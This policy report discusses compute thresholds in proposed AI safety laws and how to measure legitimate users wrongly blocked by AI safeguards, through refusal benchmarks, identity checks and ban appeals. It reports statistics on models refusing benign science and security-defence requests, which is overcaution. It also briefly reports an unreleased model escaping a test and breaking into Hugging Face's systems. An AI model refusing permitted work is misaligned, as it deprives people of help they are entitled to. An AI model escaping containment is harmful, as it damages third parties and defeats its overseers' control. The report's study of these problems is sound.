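Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, sets a lower threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says it treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks predicts that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The draft has a separate, much higher bar for stopping a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*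 (2026), the model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Sacks is right that start-ups can reach 10^25 FLOPs, which costs about $14 million at the prices above. His claim that this threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), looks weaker. Four days later, Kaplan's figures put most of the 2026 Claude models less than ten times above the threshold, if they are above it at all. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt most of Anthropic's releases. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 and adding a minimum research budget would answer the objection about start-ups.

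Congress also has a revised FRONTIER Act to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it would set a federal minimum for AI laws and recognise self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk. They rate the chance of federal legislation within a few months as poor but well above zero, and expect the states to act faster.

California's latest proposals differ on which developers to cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the trigger almost irrelevant. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker would cover only the five fastest-moving laboratories and limit the share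 of computing power they can devote to self-improving AI.

An entity-based trigger suits that bill, because only a company has a share of computing power to limit. A ranking also keeps up with the industry without anyone revising a number. However, someone must decide how to measure speed, and the sixth laboratory could be almost as fast as the fifth. A company's duties would also depend partly on what its rivals do.

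State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a report, due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update SB 53's definitions. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can predict their compute reasonably well because they plan their training runs, but Kaplan's disclosure shows how badly outsiders can misjudge it. Developers also know their research budgets in advance. Outsiders can look for a listed company's budget in its audited accounts, including those of Anthropic, which went public in November, but private companies would have to give the state access to their accounts.

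## Measuring who is wrongly blocked

Every kind of gate stops some legitimate people, from virologists whose questions are blocked to Malaysian cloud companies waiting for chips. The false positive rate is the number of legitimate users or requests blocked, divided by the total number of legitimate ones. Both numbers are hard to get, because the operator rarely knows which blocked requests were legitimate and an identity check can put people off before they apply.

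### Tests for over-refusal

Researchers usually avoid the first problem by writing requests they know to be harmless and counting how many a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first benchmark made for this purpose. XSTest has 250 safe prompts in ten categories. Some contain an alarming word, as in a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer. XSTest pairs these with prompts that really are unsafe, so a model that reacts only to the word will refuse both (*CourtGuard*, 2026).

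OR-Bench applied the same idea to 80,000 automatically generated prompts. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), it also has a harder subset for strong models and a set of toxic prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Across 32 models, the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless prompts. FORTRESS (2025) measures over-refusals and successful jailbreaks together. *DDOR* (2026) generates new test prompts with a software-testing method that narrows a failure down to the part of the input that causes it.

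Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. One method searches replies for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", but it can miss refusals worded differently. Another uses a safety classifier, LlamaGuard-3. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that the classifier usually found fewer over-refusals in fine-tuned models than the phrase search did, because a polite refusal is safe content.

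### Refusals in biology

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 protein-design requests. The requests come in sets of three that describe the same task but name different targets. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds to an ordinary human protein in the first request, a tuberculosis protein in the second, and a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents in the third.

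They counted refusals of the human-protein requests as false positives and refusals of the high-risk ones as true positives, then subtracted:

J = share of high-risk requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1, and a model that refuses both equally often scores 0. Six of the models did as follows:

| Model | Benign requests refused | High-risk requests refused | J |
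|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Kimi refused nearly every request and DeepSeek refused almost none, but they were equally poor at telling the groups apart. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests as Opus 4.6. It couldn't have refused more of the high-risk requests, because Opus 4.6 already refused them all.

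J also has a weakness, because some of the refusals that raise a model's score would block honest scientists. A protein that binds to a toxin could be an antidote, and the high-risk requests keep a legitimate research context. J measures how well a model distinguishes between targets, which is only part of distinguishing between users.

The rate also depends on what researchers count and which task they choose. Across all the models, 20% of replies to benign requests were refusals, or 38% if replies that dodged the task or left out substantial parts are included. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. An enzyme engineer could therefore be refused far more often than a structural biologist using the same model.

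*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses BioTIER-permit, a set of 144 benign science questions, some on sensitive subjects. The model Beam responded as expected to 97.2% of them, and the other models to between 97.7% and 100%. The highest false positive rate was therefore 2.8%, compared with 91.5% on RefusalBench. The two tests covered different models, but the larger difference is probably that RefusalBench's questions call for a detailed design method. A provider could honestly publish a high or a low false positive rate, depending on which test it used.

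Benchmarks like these also weight every prompt equally, although users may send one kind of request thousands of times more often than another. Linder and colleagues want frequency estimates in refusal policies, and a benchmark could use the same estimates as weights.

### Defenders refused during an attack

Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 real requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too generic to act on as refusals.

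Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs. Rates also varied across the three models, from 6.6% to 19.5%.

Students who said they had permission were refused more often than the others (21.8% against 11.6%). This may be because people mention permission mainly when they ask for something risky, so Campbell and colleagues removed those statements and tried the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But they seem to have reworded only the refused requests, and a model whose responses vary between attempts would have accepted some of those anyway. The statements probably caused some refusals, though perhaps fewer than the drop suggests.

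A refusal can also delay an urgent response. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a cloud model, which refused the request. Switching to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Claranet (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately reduced its own safeguards for the test, while Hugging Face had no way to reduce safeguards for its investigation. Most companies don't have staff who can set up a replacement model during an attack.

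Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, advises security teams to record how often models refuse them. Teams know their own requests are legitimate, so with little effort they can measure how often legitimate requests are refused, which providers can't easily calculate.

### A small share of traffic

Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of queries concern the biology of pathogens, and uses this figure to defend a deliberately crude gate that would require verification for all such queries. The estimate comes from conversations on Claude's Free and Pro plans, which Anthropic had sorted by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose names contained words such as "virus", "microb" or "infect". A similar search for any kind of biology gave 2.98%.

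If all the pathogen conversations also count as biology, the gate's effect within biology is:

0.85 / 2.98 = 28.5%

The gate would therefore stop about one in 118 conversations overall, but more than one in four conversations about biology. It could stop nearly all of a virologist's conversations.

The 0.85% is also a share of conversations, so it doesn't show how many people meet the gate. Suppose each user has 50 conversations a month. If pathogen questions were spread evenly among users, 35% of users (1 − 0.9915^50) would meet the gate at least once a month. If the questions all came from specialists who asked about nothing else, only 0.85% of users would meet it, but they would meet it in every conversation.

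The estimate leaves out business plans and software that uses Claude directly, where research companies probably do much of their work. The keyword list is also rough. It includes "neuro" and "cell", which would catch plenty of biology unrelated to pathogens, and it would miss pathogen questions filed under another topic. The estimate also doesn't include how many people could pass the check. Wybitul compares the 0.85% with the roughly 0.5% of queries that early classifiers wrongly refused. A single check is much milder than a refusal for someone with the right certificate, but someone who can't get one would be refused every time.

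### A false alarm in Claude Code

Classifiers also flag people who aren't doing specialist work. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a post on a German technology blog, describes a Claude Code session on 26 September 2026. A classifier labelled the session "cyber", Opus 5.5 stopped in the middle of an answer, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer sometimes does security research but was not planning any offensive work that day, and had run into the same block several times while tracing a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic acknowledged in its notice that the safeguards can flag work unrelated to cybersecurity.

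The interruption was minor, since the session continued and van de Meer could have edited the message and tried again. But to avoid more interruptions, van de Meer applied to Anthropic's verification programme the same day, submitting a government photo ID and using the blog as part of the evidence. Van de Meer thinks Anthropic is right to restrict this kind of help, but the action-level gate's mistake still led a legitimate user to hand over an identity document.

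### People missing from the denial rate

A provider that checks identities could publish the share of applicants it turns down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to do so for its trusted access programme. Even if they did, the figure would leave out everyone who never applied. Take 1,000 legitimate security workers, with invented numbers:

| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Could use the model in their work | 1,000 |
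| Meet the rules on country, documents and equipment | 700 |
| Apply | 400 |
| Get approval | 360 |

The provider would report a denial rate of 10%, although 64% of the people it meant to serve have no access.

Some people drop out because they can't meet the requirements. Someone waiting for a replacement passport may have no ID Anthropic accepts, and someone in an unsupported region can't get Daybreak. Others may decide applying isn't worth it. OpenAI makes individuals meet the paid-plan and security-key requirements before they start the identity check, so they have to spend money before they learn whether they will pass.

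The checks also make mistakes, and an average error rate can hide that some groups are wrongly rejected far more often than others. If a face check wrongly rejected 20% of a group that made up 5% of applicants, and 1% of everyone else, its overall error rate would still be under 2%. A provider should therefore measure failures separately by age, skin tone and type of document. The two companies don't seem to have published such figures either.

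Access may also depend on an employer. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, notes that only researchers at the partner companies could use the model. Of 18,650 researchers credited with finding flaws before the launch, 2,783 had reported at least one in a Glasswing company's software. Those who worked elsewhere and kept searching that software after the launch had to compete with the companies' own AI-assisted teams. Freelancers can now apply for Mythos, but only at Anthropic's lowest tier.

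Universities can also hold up access that a provider has granted. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing. Five accepted only certain types of institution, and seven published nothing about whether recipients used what they were given. Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace at an American university whose rules require staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even a free AI tool. After 18 days, the request had received only an automatic ticket. The provider could still count the workspace as a success, so Lavinda suggests that programmes track how many awards lead to any use.

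Approval may not last, either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that none of the programmes African evaluation projects relied on offered long-term access that renews automatically. Researchers had to apply again for each project or when their credit ran out.

### How the burden falls

Action-level gates mostly cause short interruptions for many people, while actor-level gates shut out fewer people for much longer. Suppose a classifier wrongly interrupts 10,000 people for three minutes each, and an identity check wrongly excludes 50 people who would each have saved ten hours by using the model. Both errors waste 500 hours in total, but some of the 50 may lose a contract, while few of the 10,000 will remember the interruption.

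This comparison depends on the user's profession. If a model refuses an enzyme engineer 83.6% of the time, an action-level gate is nearly as bad for that engineer as exclusion. An identity check would help, provided the engineer could pass it.

#### What applicants hand over

An identity check also burdens the people it approves. In the example above, 400 people would give the provider their documents so that 360 could have access. Wybitul estimates that the check costs under $2 per person, but stolen records can harm users for years because they can't change their faces as they would a password.

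The records are more sensitive when the provider can connect them to requests. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks, because the system would link a real name to questions on subjects such as a dangerous virus, and recommends privacy-preserving methods for logging and auditing. Zero-retention agreements avoid such records, but according to van de Meer, Anthropic's programme in September 2026 excluded organisations that had these agreements. A security firm that had promised its clients not to store their data had to break that promise or stay out of the programme.

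### Appeals

A user blocked by a classifier can often reword the request and try again, but one who fails an identity check depends on the provider to reconsider. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing OpenAI's document check and then being told that the identity "couldn't be verified" or the account was ineligible. Anthropic's programme had approved the researcher immediately. An OpenAI employee replied that the process allowed no retries or appeals, though OpenAI's current help page says some people may get another attempt.

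In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user lost their approval in July 2026 when their paid plan lapsed. The user paid again and reapplied several times, but got neither an approval nor a clear refusal. Both threads give only the user's side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons in either case.

Banned users of Claude do have a formal appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells them to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, and warns that replies are slower than normal. Anthropic also publishes the results:

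| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or received stronger ones. The published numbers fit all three explanations.

The appeal figures don't give a false positive rate either. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and overturned about 0.4% of those bans (Anthropic, 2026). This is probably too low as an error rate, because about 96.5% of the bans were never appealed, and some of those users may have been innocent. The 10.6% of appeals that succeeded is probably too high, since resellers who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to contest each ban. Neither figure counts the ban of a harmless user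 in an unsupported country as a mistake, because Anthropic's rules allow it to ban accounts created there.

Anthropic could get a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone had appealed. If reviewers judged 20 of 1,000 bans wrong, the error rate would be about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. Across 11.4 million bans, that would be between 150,000 and 350,000 wrongly banned accounts, compared with the 42,000 that Anthropic restored. The same method would work for refused applications and blocked requests if reviewers had enough information to recognise the legitimate ones.
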